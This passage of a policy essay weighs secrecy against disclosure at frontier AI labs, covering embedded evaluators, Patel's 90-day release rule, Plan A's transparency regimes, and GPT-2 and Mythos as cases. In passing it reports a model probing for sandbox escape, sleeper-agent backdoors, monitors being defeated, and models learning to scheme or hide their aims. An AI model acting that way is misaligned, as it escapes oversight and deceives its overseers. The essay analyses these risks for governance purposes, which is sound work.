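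Anonymous warnings are a poor substitute for disclosure. The public can't examine the tests that frightened these employees, so readers can dismiss the story as hype or imagine something worse than what happened. An evaluator with access to the same models could resolve much of this uncertainty, but under Transluce's terms it would have to omit the results about unreleased models from its public report.

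### What defenders of secrecy can reply

Defenders of secrecy can reply that scrutiny doesn't have to come from outside. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how a secret project run by the US government could check itself. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to block the training of new models. Internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe before each new stage. Employees could raise concerns anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to record and resolve them.

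She also proposes an emergency channel modelled on one that US intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. That speed would matter if a model began to misbehave, and a public debate couldn't match it.

Vetted insiders also have the advantage of seeing the training process that METR could not ask about. Labs find and disclose some problems themselves. OpenAI, for example, published its finding from an internal test that a new model kept looking for ways out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

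The main difficulty is independence. Insiders answer to the same leaders, may share the same assumptions and know what a delay would do to the project's position in the race. A board with real authority would help if the people it might have to overrule did not choose its members. OpenAI itself describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation", and even honest insiders can't provide that protection.

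A second reply is that security helps to contain misaligned AI. A cable with limited bandwidth slows both a thief copying a model's weights and a model trying to copy itself out. Security also keeps saboteurs away. AI Frontiers cites experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that pass every safety test but misbehave when they encounter a trigger. A spy who planted such behaviour in an internal model could corrupt the later models it helps to train.

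This is a strong argument for guarding weights, networks and training data, and Kokotajlo also wanted to keep the weights away from terrorists. But the argument doesn't justify hiding a lab's test results. Strict security does hinder detection when it divides researchers into compartments, because someone who sees only a small part of a project may never notice that two harmless-looking anomalies are related. Auditors who can see into every compartment would reduce that problem, but they would also add a few more people who could leak.

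Detailed disclosure can also help people who want to misuse AI. A precise description of how a METR researcher defeated Anthropic's monitors would be useful to a hostile employee, and it might end up in the training data of a model that the monitors are supposed to watch. Software companies have long handled this by fixing a flaw before publishing it, and OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors include delays for this purpose. Some failures have no quick fix, so a lab could postpone publication indefinitely. It could still announce immediately that the monitoring had failed, without explaining how.

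### Which kinds of disclosure weaken a lead

Disclosing information for scrutiny can help a lab's competitors, but labs keep far more secret than they need to in order to stay ahead. Reports of misbehaviour give competitors little to copy, and neither, usually, does the reasoning in a safety case. A lab can explain why it thinks its monitors would catch a rogue deployment without explaining how it trained the model. News of a breakthrough in capability helps competitors more, but governments and the public also need it.

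Giving a small team confidential access adds little risk of a leak. In the earlier example, 30 people know a secret, and each has a 1% chance per year of passing it on. Telling six evaluators as well lowers the secret's chance of lasting a year from 74% to 70%. Giving 10,000 outside researchers access is riskier because some could train competing models on the model's answers, although a lab can limit how much each researcher uses the model and watch for suspicious patterns.

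The hardest case is publishing details of how a lab trains its models. Outsiders may need those details to judge whether training taught a model to hide its aims, but rivals could use them to catch up. Even then, a lab that gives up part of its lead can end up safer. Suppose publishing cuts the share of hidden failures that everyone misses from 60% to 40%. Publishing then reduces the lab's own risk unless the shorter lead makes hidden failures more than one and a half times as common. That could happen if the lab would have spent its whole lead on safety work, but losing a few weeks makes little difference to safety if the lab would have spent them building the next model. Publishing could still increase the total risk by bringing careless rivals to the frontier, so giving outsiders confidential access is better as long as it lets them judge whether the model learned to hide its aims.

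By this standard, some existing restrictions are hard to defend. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models covers findings that would be useless to a competitor, such as whether a model lied to its testers. It applies to the company's least visible models, and OpenAI alone decides whether and when to release them. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them but is a small group of insiders.

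## Disclosure rules that open some things and close others

A lab can follow a policy of differential disclosure, releasing whatever helps careful developers and critics more than it helps rivals or people who want to do harm, and withholding the rest. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2016. Although he worried about a close race, he thought partial openness was desirable if it let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals.

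### Sorting research by who can use it

The table applies this policy to five kinds of information, for a lab acting alone.

| | Who gains most from release | Main danger | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques | Every developer, including careless ones | Some also make models more useful | Publish |
| Goals and plans | Governments, critics and the public | Outsiders may believe false statements | Publish, with evidence |
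| Capability results | Governments and people who defend computer systems | Rivals learn what is possible | Publish the result but not the method |
| Algorithms | Rivals with enough chips | Rivals catch up | Withhold the most valuable |
| Model weights | Anyone who can run the model | Nobody can recall them | Release once defences are ready |

Publishing a company's goals for its model gives rivals almost nothing to copy, but outsiders struggle to check whether those are the real goals. The company could be secretly training the model to favour the company. Only evidence about the training would reveal this, so a statement of goals is worth little without some of that evidence.

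Before a lab publishes information that could help attackers, it has to ask whether defenders can act on it first. Suppose a lab discovers a trick that fools the monitoring systems many companies use. If it publishes the trick, attackers can use it until the companies fix their systems. Suppose also that if the lab says nothing, there is a 30% chance that attackers find the trick themselves and have a year to use it. Silence then exposes the companies for 3.6 months on average, so publishing is safer if a fix takes one month but more dangerous if it takes six. Warning the companies privately first is usually better than either, provided the lab can trust them all.

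No fix can reach every copy of released weights, which is a reason for more caution, but defenders can use the weights too. Microsoft (2026) and the other signatories of July's industry letter argue that open models let many separate teams find and repair vulnerabilities. CSET points out that oversight of open models relies on transparency from users, which criminals won't provide.

The date of release may matter as much as the decision to release. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in common software, and the lab gives defenders early access six months before releasing the weights. If defenders need four months to fix the flaws, the lab can release the weights safely. If they need a year, attackers have six months to exploit the flaws that remain. The best open-weight models were about six months behind the best closed ones in 2026, so defenders may have only about six months whatever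 the leading lab decides.

### Patel's 90-day rule

A lab could follow all of these defaults and still keep its strongest model to itself. To prevent this, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that no lab be allowed to use a model to help build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. His rule amends Amodei's proposal for a waiting period, which would let a lab keep the model private in the meantime.

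Labs would not have to release every model, and they could take as long as they needed to add safeguards, but the 90-day wait would start only on release. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June, so under this rule it could not have used them for AI research until about September. The total wait can therefore be more than twice as long. A lab could shorten it by finishing its safeguards sooner, which is a healthy incentive if the lab hires more safety staff but a dangerous one if it skips tests.

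Patel hopes that the rule would give labs more practice at fixing alignment problems, alert the public and governments, stop one company from gaining too much power, and weaken the race. Without it, he expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Before a release, a lab has to build safeguards and user interfaces, arrange hosting with cloud companies, and satisfy its lawyers. It also has to train the model for tasks such as designing slides, which its own researchers may not need. If each new model threatens more people's jobs, releasing it could also provoke a political reaction that secret use would not.

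Customers may become less important to the labs. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from Situational Awareness, the investment fund Aschenbrenner founded. According to the letter, Anthropic accounts for about a third of the world's use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. By the letter's estimate, more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. Anthropic still needs revenue to pay for chips, but these figures suggest it already uses most of them to build AI rather than to serve customers.

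Some models may be too dangerous to release. A determined user might trick one into helping to make a biological weapon, and the lab's monitoring might miss it. Patel replies that a lab that can't trust a model with the public certainly shouldn't trust it to build a more powerful one. He argues that monitors that miss a user making a weapon could also miss a group of agents corrupting the next model's training data. He considers the problems a lab must solve before releasing a model to be a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor.

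It is plausible that internal use is the greater danger when the problem is misalignment, but not when it is misuse. A model that faithfully does whatever it is told is much more dangerous in a terrorist's hands than in the hands of closely supervised researchers. Patel's rule would keep the lab from using such a model for research until its safeguards could withstand millions of users, some of whom would try thousands of prompts. People who want AI to slow down may welcome that delay, but they can't justify it by saying that internal use is the greater danger. A regulator could exempt models whose only problem is misuse, but labs would then have a reason to describe every problem as misuse.

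Public use is also an imperfect test of safety. AdamYedidia supports the rule but doubts that a trouble-free release shows a model can safely build its successor. Patel would let public models refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them to catch up during the wait. Users would then never see a model do the work that worries him most, but evaluators embedded in the lab could watch the unrestricted version.

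Patel wants the rule to bind the whole industry. A lab that followed it alone would give its competitors several months to catch up, and neither he nor Amodei expects a lab to accept that.

### The four regimes in Plan A

Patel's rule would give people access to models but keep the methods behind them secret. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends disclosing the methods too, as part of a deal between the United States and China. The weights would not be released, but people could still use the models through a service. Companies that open anything today mostly release the weights and keep the methods secret. In Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren’t Enough*, the computer scientist James Landay says that released weights let people know they can run a model. He thinks they also need to know whether they can trust it, improve it and build on it.

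Plan A, the group's preferred future, compares four ways to arrange who sees what. In all four, each of the two governments can check how the other uses its chips, and the weights are secure against the strongest states.

| Regime | What the public sees | What researchers and auditors see | Algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all algorithms, code and experiments, but not weights | The same, plus monitoring to check that nobody cheats | About 67% |
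| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, perhaps with redactions | The work inside a secure site, which people can enter and leave | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing about the research | The work inside a secure site, which they cannot leave or communicate from | About 14% |
| Shutdown | No large-scale research exists to see | Declared chips and data centres, which they inspect | No estimate |

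Under total research transparency, companies would still own their data centres, but they would train models and run experiments only at sites that log everything for American and Chinese monitors. Nobody, including the companies' own researchers, could look at the weights directly. Anyone could request the code or the models' written reasoning, or buy computing time to run experiments on a half-trained model. To prevent weight smuggling, each site would send out only about one megabyte of data a second. People would bid for a share of that connection, and a public archive would keep a copy of everything sent over it.

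That limit would still let a two-terabyte model through in about 23 days if the transfer took up the whole connection, so the site would also have to detect weights disguised as ordinary results. The public archive would help, because a thief would have to fool everyone who studied it.

Filtered transparency puts the researchers inside a secure site with auditors from both countries. The group expects algorithms to leak mainly through the researchers, who can remember what they saw. Algorithmic security prevents this by keeping researchers and auditors on site, so the public has to trust the auditors almost completely. Under a shutdown, which bans research that needs a lot of computing power, inspectors have to find chips but don't have to understand algorithms.

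The authors call their leakage estimates very rough and would like security experts to make better ones. They estimate that total transparency leaks only two thirds of progress, because some progress consists of large data sets or software tuned to particular hardware, which outsiders can't easily copy. If open research makes ten years' worth of progress, a covert project would receive about 6.7 years' worth under total transparency, 4.7 under filtered transparency and 1.4 under algorithmic security. Filtering keeps back two years' worth, and confining the researchers, as algorithmic security does, keeps back another 3.3. On these estimates, filtered transparency could give up much of the public scrutiny for less than half of the available protection.

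### Why the authors would share algorithms

The group prefers total transparency mainly because it would improve decisions. If a government had to judge a new kind of model in secret, the only experts with up-to-date knowledge would work for the companies it was regulating. If the evidence were public, academics and competitors could challenge a company's safety case and look for signs that a company or government had secretly trained a model to be loyal to it. The group's second reason is that this scrutiny would make power harder to abuse.

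Shared algorithms would also remove much of the reward for racing. The paper's example is neuralese, in which a model reasons in numbers that monitors can't read. Each company has a reason to work on it in case a competitor does. If every company could see and copy such work immediately, the first to adopt neuralese would gain little and make its own model harder to monitor. Each company could also see that no competitor was working on it.

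The faster others can copy a published method, the more the reward for finding it shrinks. Suppose a company spends $100 million to find a method that earns it an extra $20 million for each month it has the method to itself. A year of secrecy brings in $240 million, so the search is worthwhile. If the company publishes the method and competitors copy it in two months, it brings in only $40 million and the company loses money. But a method worth $60 million a month would still pay for itself in those two months.

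Publication can even speed up research, because scientists like credit for their discoveries and build on each other's work. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement reports that Romeo Dean, who helped write Plan A, said on a podcast that he found a version of this argument compelling. Dean said that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. That seems right, because transparency discourages a company from sacrificing safety for an advantage it can't keep, but it won't stop everyone from looking for better algorithms.

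### Objections to total research transparency

Anyone with hidden chips could use the published algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The group calculates that a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

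A covert project with 1.5% of the chips would need methods about 66 times as efficient as the published ones to match the open projects' effective computing power. At the threefold annual improvement that RAND cites, that is a lead of nearly four years. But the covert project might not need to match them, because Plan A holds the open projects below an agreed ceiling on capability, and a hidden one could overtake them with far fewer chips. Plan A therefore proposes that regulators steer companies away from new algorithms and towards improvements from more computing power.

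Published algorithms could also make old models dangerous. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the Alignment Forum's copy of the announcement, worries that people could use new techniques to upgrade open-weight models they already have. Keeping new weights secret would not prevent that. Another commenter argues that governments should prefer plans they can amend later because so much is uncertain, and nobody can withdraw published research.

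One critic in the discussion of the announcement wants nearly the opposite of total transparency, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods. These restrictions would be intended to slow research. One Plan A author was open to the idea if it gained enough political support, but warned that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another participant pointed out that if the US and Chinese governments both knew a very efficient algorithm, either could run it in secret, even if the algorithm were kept from everyone else.

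Even with full access, regulators might react too slowly. In the same discussion, a commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a paper about making its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the method also makes the model smarter, but the paper is too vague for them to reconstruct it. While regulators discuss it, European and American companies copy the technique. A month later there are signs that it makes models more likely to scheme, but by then many companies depend on it. Real regulators face the same difficulty, because companies can adopt a method once they decide it works, before governments have agreed that it is dangerous.

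Plan A also needs a way to settle such disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for offering few options between arguing and destroying the other country's data centres. A threat that severe might deter open cheating, but neither side would want to carry it out over an ambiguous paper.

Under Plan A, companies would lose some of their most valuable property. Séb Krier, who has worked for the UK government, objected to this "forced IP diffusion". In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the group agreed that the plan would significantly reduce the labs' profits but said it did not favour nationalising them. Cotra adds that the United States would have to give up a large part of its lead over China. Cotra notes that computing power is another large part of that lead, but Plan A also regulates competition in computing power and would probably reduce that part of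 the lead too.

The paper itself raises the objection that companies unable to hide bad results may avoid research that could produce them, such as tests of whether a model deceives people. A deal could require those tests, though regulators would have to know which ones to ask for. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and other companies would see the results, so a company would have less to fear from running the tests.

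It is also unclear how well outsiders could check a model without its weights. The group argued in its reply to Krier that code and training data are easier to audit than weights. Commenters answered that many tools for examining a model's inner workings need the weights, which may also reveal behaviour the model learned by trial and error. An author then conceded that most of the training data would be closed to direct inspection under the plan, so outsiders would have to rely partly on AI to audit it. They could still run experiments on the models inside the sites, but "total research transparency" would be incomplete.

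One of the authors said that total transparency was the best option but not essential to Plan A, and that looser arrangements, such as filtered transparency, would also fit.

### What Cotra thinks is attainable

Cotra expects society to settle for outside audits. She thinks audits can achieve a lot, but anything less than full transparency makes it harder to know whether to trust AI systems.

In September, Cotra (2026) set out a more immediate goal in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. She proposes that investigators instead produce new evidence about the risk of losing control of AI and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

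She sees three benefits. Companies would learn from each other's safety work, which they now do mostly through public papers because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from faster progress, could help decide what standards labs should meet. Everyone could judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a lenient one.

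Cotra's goal fits differential disclosure well, but the first benefit requires companies to publish more detail than they do now. A lab can copy a competitor's monitoring system only if it knows how that system works. Some of those details will also help rivals build better models, so companies will want to remove them. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to negotiate redactions. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

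### Openness by one side and openness by agreement

Publishing alone affects a country's lead very differently from publishing under an agreement. Suppose the leading country discovers one year's worth of new methods each year and its rival discovers 0.7 years' worth. Suppose also that the two never discover the same thing, and that publishing passes 67% of a country's discoveries to the other, which is the group's figure for total transparency. The table shows how many years' worth of new methods each country has after a year.

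| Who publishes | Leader | Rival | Change in the leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| Only the leader | 1.00 | 1.37 | −0.37 |
| Both | 1.47 | 1.37 | +0.10 |
| Only the rival | 1.47 | 0.70 | +0.77 |

The leader loses ground if only it publishes, but it gains a little if both countries publish, and both then learn much more than they would alone. But whatever the other country does, each improves its relative position by keeping its own discoveries secret, so a promise to publish is worth little unless each country can check that the other is keeping it.

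Aschenbrenner's 2024 case for closure deals with the second row of the table. His six premises are reasons for a country not to give its methods to a rival that gives nothing back, but they don't show that it should refuse an exchange. He separately dismissed treaties because he thought either side could too easily break out of one and race to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project proposes to address this by monitoring chips, which are much harder to hide than algorithms. If the group is right that a covert project would need more than a decade, a secret breakout is much less tempting than Aschenbrenner assumed.

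An agreement would also affect how dangerous a smaller lead is. In the racing game by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity towards the runner-up. Cutting the lead from 0.30 to 0.10 therefore makes the leader less safe unless enmity falls by at least two-thirds. Plan A aims to reduce enmity by sharing the benefits and putting both countries under the same ceiling, so that neither has to fear what the other will do with a small lead.

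Whether such an agreement could last is much less certain. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, and suggests that China might accept because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. But the same reasoning gives the United States less cause to accept, unless it fears the race more than it values winning. Arms control also has a mixed record: the START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI deal collapsed, each side would keep what it had learned, and the United States would start the new race with a smaller lead.

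A national law would fall between the two cases. If it made all American labs publish safety evidence or follow Patel's rule, none would lose ground to another by complying, as with the shared security rules Aschenbrenner wanted. The law could not bind Chinese labs, so it would work best for information that helps critics more than it helps rivals.

A government that hopes for an agreement with China also has a reason not to publish its best algorithms beforehand, because China would have less to gain from signing if it already had them. Publishing evidence that advanced AI is dangerous, however, might help persuade China to sign.

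## Deciding when to close without knowing how near the end is

According to the case for closure, a lab should stop publishing when AGI is near, but nobody can observe how much time is left. Bostrom wrote that a project might start open and close "at the appropriate time", without explaining how anyone would recognise that time. OpenAI's Charter has no criterion for recognising it either. A lab therefore has to pick a date under uncertainty and can close too early or too late.

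### The odds that justify closing

In the illustrative model where the cost of secrecy grows each year, a leader that closes gains 0.45 years of progress on its rival if the contest lasts three years. If the contest lasts ten years and the lab stays closed throughout, it loses 2 years. If *p* is the chance of the three-year contest, the lab can expect to gain

0.45*p* − 2(1 − *p*)

Closing extends the lab's lead on average only if *p* is above about 82%. If *p* is 50%, closing shortens the lead by about nine months on average.

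If the lab can reopen after three years, it avoids the loss, because it gains 0.45 years and secrecy then stops harming it. This assumes that its researchers return to their old habits immediately and that it keeps secret the methods it found while closed. If it publishes those methods too, its rival catches up and the lab loses its gain.

In practice a lab can't be sure that it will reopen. Let *s* be the chance that its secrecy lasts the full ten years. Closing is then worthwhile only if (1 − *p*) × *s* is below about 18%.

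| Chance of a three-year contest | Closing pays if the chance that secrecy sticks is below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 23% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 70% | 61% |
| 82% or more | any level |

A lab that can reliably reopen can therefore close on much weaker evidence that AGI is near. Without that ability, it would need confidence that few forecasters could defend, given that one leading forecaster's median date for an automated coder moved by at least two years in three months.

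A lab loses little at first by waiting for better evidence. If the contest lasts three years, a lab that waits a year before closing gains 0.40 years instead of 0.45, a difference of 18 days. If it waits two years, it gains only 0.25. Waiting takes away a larger share of the gain if the rival still has six months of published work to absorb. Closing then gains 0.25 years with three years left, 0.20 with two and only 0.05 with one, so a lab that waits until it is certain may gain almost nothing by closing.

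*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay is worthwhile only if our knowledge or the action itself will improve enough to outweigh what is lost by waiting. Delaying closure might meet both conditions for a year or so, since measurements of AI's effect on research are improving and labs are still building the security that secrecy would require.

### What a lab can and cannot undo

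A lab can't recall a published method, and it can lose control of a release it meant to make gradually. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

But rivals would usually have found a published method eventually, so the lab permanently loses only the delay, which matters much less if AGI is far off. By contrast, a lab can lift secrecy at any time, but the people who benefit from it have reasons not to. American secrecy about atomic research long outlasted the war that justified it.

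Strong security takes years to build, but a lab can start building it before deciding whether to close. It can order secure hardware, vet staff and build isolated networks while it continues to publish. If AGI turns out to be far off, the lab has wasted some money but kept the help of outsiders. The draft standard for the highest security level takes this approach, aiming for defences that a lab could activate within six months of deciding to. A lab that has them ready can decide much later, with better evidence, than one that needs two years to build them.

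Preparation works better for model weights than for ideas. Dividing researchers into compartments changes how they work from the first day, so a lab can't hold that measure in reserve as easily as it can keep a building unused.

### GPT-2 as an early case

OpenAI faced a smaller version of this decision in February 2019. Its language model GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and fake social media posts. OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. Its concern was misuse rather than a race to AGI, but it quoted its Charter's prediction that it would publish less and suggested that this decision might be the beginning of that change.

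OpenAI admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to limit how many did so at first while the field discussed the implications. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and sharing the largest with selected partners.

The delay kept the technology scarce only briefly. In August, two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, replicated GPT-2. OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. When OpenAI released the full version in November, its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.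 Other developers had released larger models since August, so even this mild restriction had slightly outlasted its original purpose, but OpenAI had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

The lack of misuse doesn't prove that the fears were baseless, since withholding the model might have prevented some misuse. But that explanation is weak for the last few months, when other people already had equally good models. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back at the decision in *Import AI 375* in 2024. He wrote that all the misuses OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly much later and with much better systems. He concluded that people in AI policy have a poor record of predicting when harms will arrive and how large and severe they will be. A lab that plans to close near the end has to get this kind of prediction right.

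Clark also thought OpenAI had exaggerated its ability to control the technology. He put the cost of training GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 five years later. He suspected that withholding the model had produced more copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides some support for this, from an interview with one of the Brown students. The two students had wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily replicate the model and that partial publication was therefore futile. A frontier lab's secrets are harder to reproduce today because few people have the chips, but a rival that has them might respond to a closure the same way.

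### What the episode did to trust

The most common reaction in the news and on Twitter was that OpenAI had staged a publicity stunt, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer again called a model too dangerous for the public until Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026. In a familiar reaction, Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). When Anthropic released a version with safeguards two months later, the critic Gary Marcus remarked that the world had not ended (*The revenge of Claude Mythos*). Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* praised the model but sympathized with people who saw the warnings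 as marketing.

GPT-2 explains only part of this skepticism. Altman runs a competitor, and some security experts doubted the Mythos warning because they had expected AI to reach that level. But when a developer withholds a model and then releases it without disaster, the public can't easily tell whether its precautions worked or it exaggerated the danger. Each such episode probably makes the next warning a little less effective.

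Anthropic had far better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while its predecessor had managed two in several hundred attempts. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, it completed 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, though against weak defences. A lab that says AGI is a year away can't offer proof of this kind, because nobody can check a forecast the way engineers can check a software flaw.

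### Why a lab's word is weak evidence

Labs profit from secrecy whether or not AGI is near. Sutskever admitted in 2023 that OpenAI was withholding its methods for competitive reasons. Even a sudden silence may be routine. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, models how AI companies time their releases and finds that, if controlling the flow of news is cheap enough, a company does best to briefly stop publishing performance and safety results before a major release. Outsiders then couldn't tell from the silence alone whether the lab was approaching AGI or preparing a product.

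A rough calculation shows how much a lab's motive matters. Suppose outsiders think a three-year contest and a ten-year contest are equally likely, and the lab would announce that it was time to close in 90% of three-year contests. If it would also announce this in 70% of ten-year contests, because it benefits from secrecy either way, the announcement raises the chance of a three-year contest only from 50% to 56%. If it would announce this in just 10% of ten-year contests, the chance rises to 90%, which is enough to justify even permanent closure.

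Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that organisations rarely suffer commercially by predicting disaster. But labs may also have reasons to understate how close AGI is. Bostrom observed that openness about capabilities would make it easier for a government to see when to take control of a project, so a lab that wants to stay independent might prefer to seem less advanced.

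A lab that says it is closing because AGI is near would be more convincing if it also did things that a lab with only commercial motives would avoid, such as giving evaluators the underlying data and setting a date for reopening. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, wanted established processes for publication decisions, partly so that labs could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. Such processes are also needed to keep labs from using the nearness of AGI as an excuse.

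### Measured acceleration as a trigger

A trigger agreed in advance would give the labs less discretion over when to close. The most relevant measure is how much AI has sped up AI research, since that affects both the time remaining and the value of a lead. But METR's range for the speedup at Anthropic was so wide that a rule to close at double the earlier pace might already have taken effect or be far from it. A one-off jump from a new kind of model could also trigger the rule.

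Even an imperfect trigger is useful if closure is reversible. Suppose short and long contests are equally likely at first, and the trigger goes off in 80% of short contests and 20% of long ones. When it goes off, the chance of a short contest is 80%, just below the 82% needed to justify permanent closure. But closing is still the better choice if there is at least a one-in-ten chance that the lab would reopen in a long contest.

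### Capability thresholds and rivals' lag

A capability threshold is easier to state. For example, a lab might close once its AI can complete a major research project without human help. But Anthropic's tests have often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. People can also correctly predict what a model could be used for but be wrong by years about when it will matter, as happened with GPT-2. A threshold high enough to prevent false alarms might be crossed only after a fast takeoff had begun.

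Requiring both acceleration and a capability threshold before closing would reduce false alarms. If each trigger were as reliable as the one in the example and their errors were independent, then when both went off, the chance of a short contest would be 94%. But the triggers would probably rely on some of the same benchmarks, so a flaw in those benchmarks could set off both.

How far rivals lag behind a lab indicates whether secrecy would do any good. In 2019 OpenAI considered how easily others could build similar models when deciding what to release. The lag that matters is how long a rival would need to find a particular method by itself. A rival that mainly lacks chips may have much weaker models but still find the method quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that the people who gain most from a publication are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it independently.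 A lab could look for such rivals by timing how long others take to match results it has announced without explanation, but they might hide their success.

Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against publishing something just because another group soon will. If every lab reasons this way, each can use the others as its reason to publish, and nobody holds anything back. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A lag trigger that considers only what one lab would achieve by holding back could therefore rule out closure even when it would work if labs closed together.

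### Who should declare that the time has come

The labs have the best data, but they also have the worst conflict of interest because they may profit from secrecy. Embedded evaluators are less likely to profit from it, but they see only some of the data and depend on the labs for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access to new models, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access for reporting unflattering results. A similar board could judge whether a trigger for closure had been met, if it could demand evidence from several labs and the labs did not choose its members.

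A government could enforce the decision on every lab in its territory, which no board could do alone. But it might also want secrecy for its own reasons, such as gaining a military advantage or avoiding embarrassment. Clark called policy "a ratchet", because governments rarely give back powers they receive. On that view, a government that can order closure is likely to raise *s*, the chance that secrecy sticks, so it needs stronger evidence before using the power.

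Making closure expire unless renewed would counteract this. Each year, the board could require fresh evidence that the contest was still likely to be short, and publish its reasons with only the technical details removed. It should not treat the size of the lead as enough evidence, because the lead can look secure for years after secrecy has started to do harm. During the closed years, the labs would still have to fund outside collaborations and let their researchers join them, or there might be few outside researchers left to share work with when the labs reopened.

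Clark remained confident in one recommendation from 2019, that governments should measure AI capabilities systematically. Such measurement would be useful whether AGI is near or far, and it need not involve publishing any lab's methods. Publishing the results would also make public triggers less revealing. In one version of Buhai's model, a company announces in advance the conditions under which it will go quiet, so its silence reveals that those conditions hold. A lab that closed under a public trigger would likewise reveal to its rivals that it had reached the decisive stage, and they might speed up. The closure would reveal much less if governments had already been publishing regular measurements.
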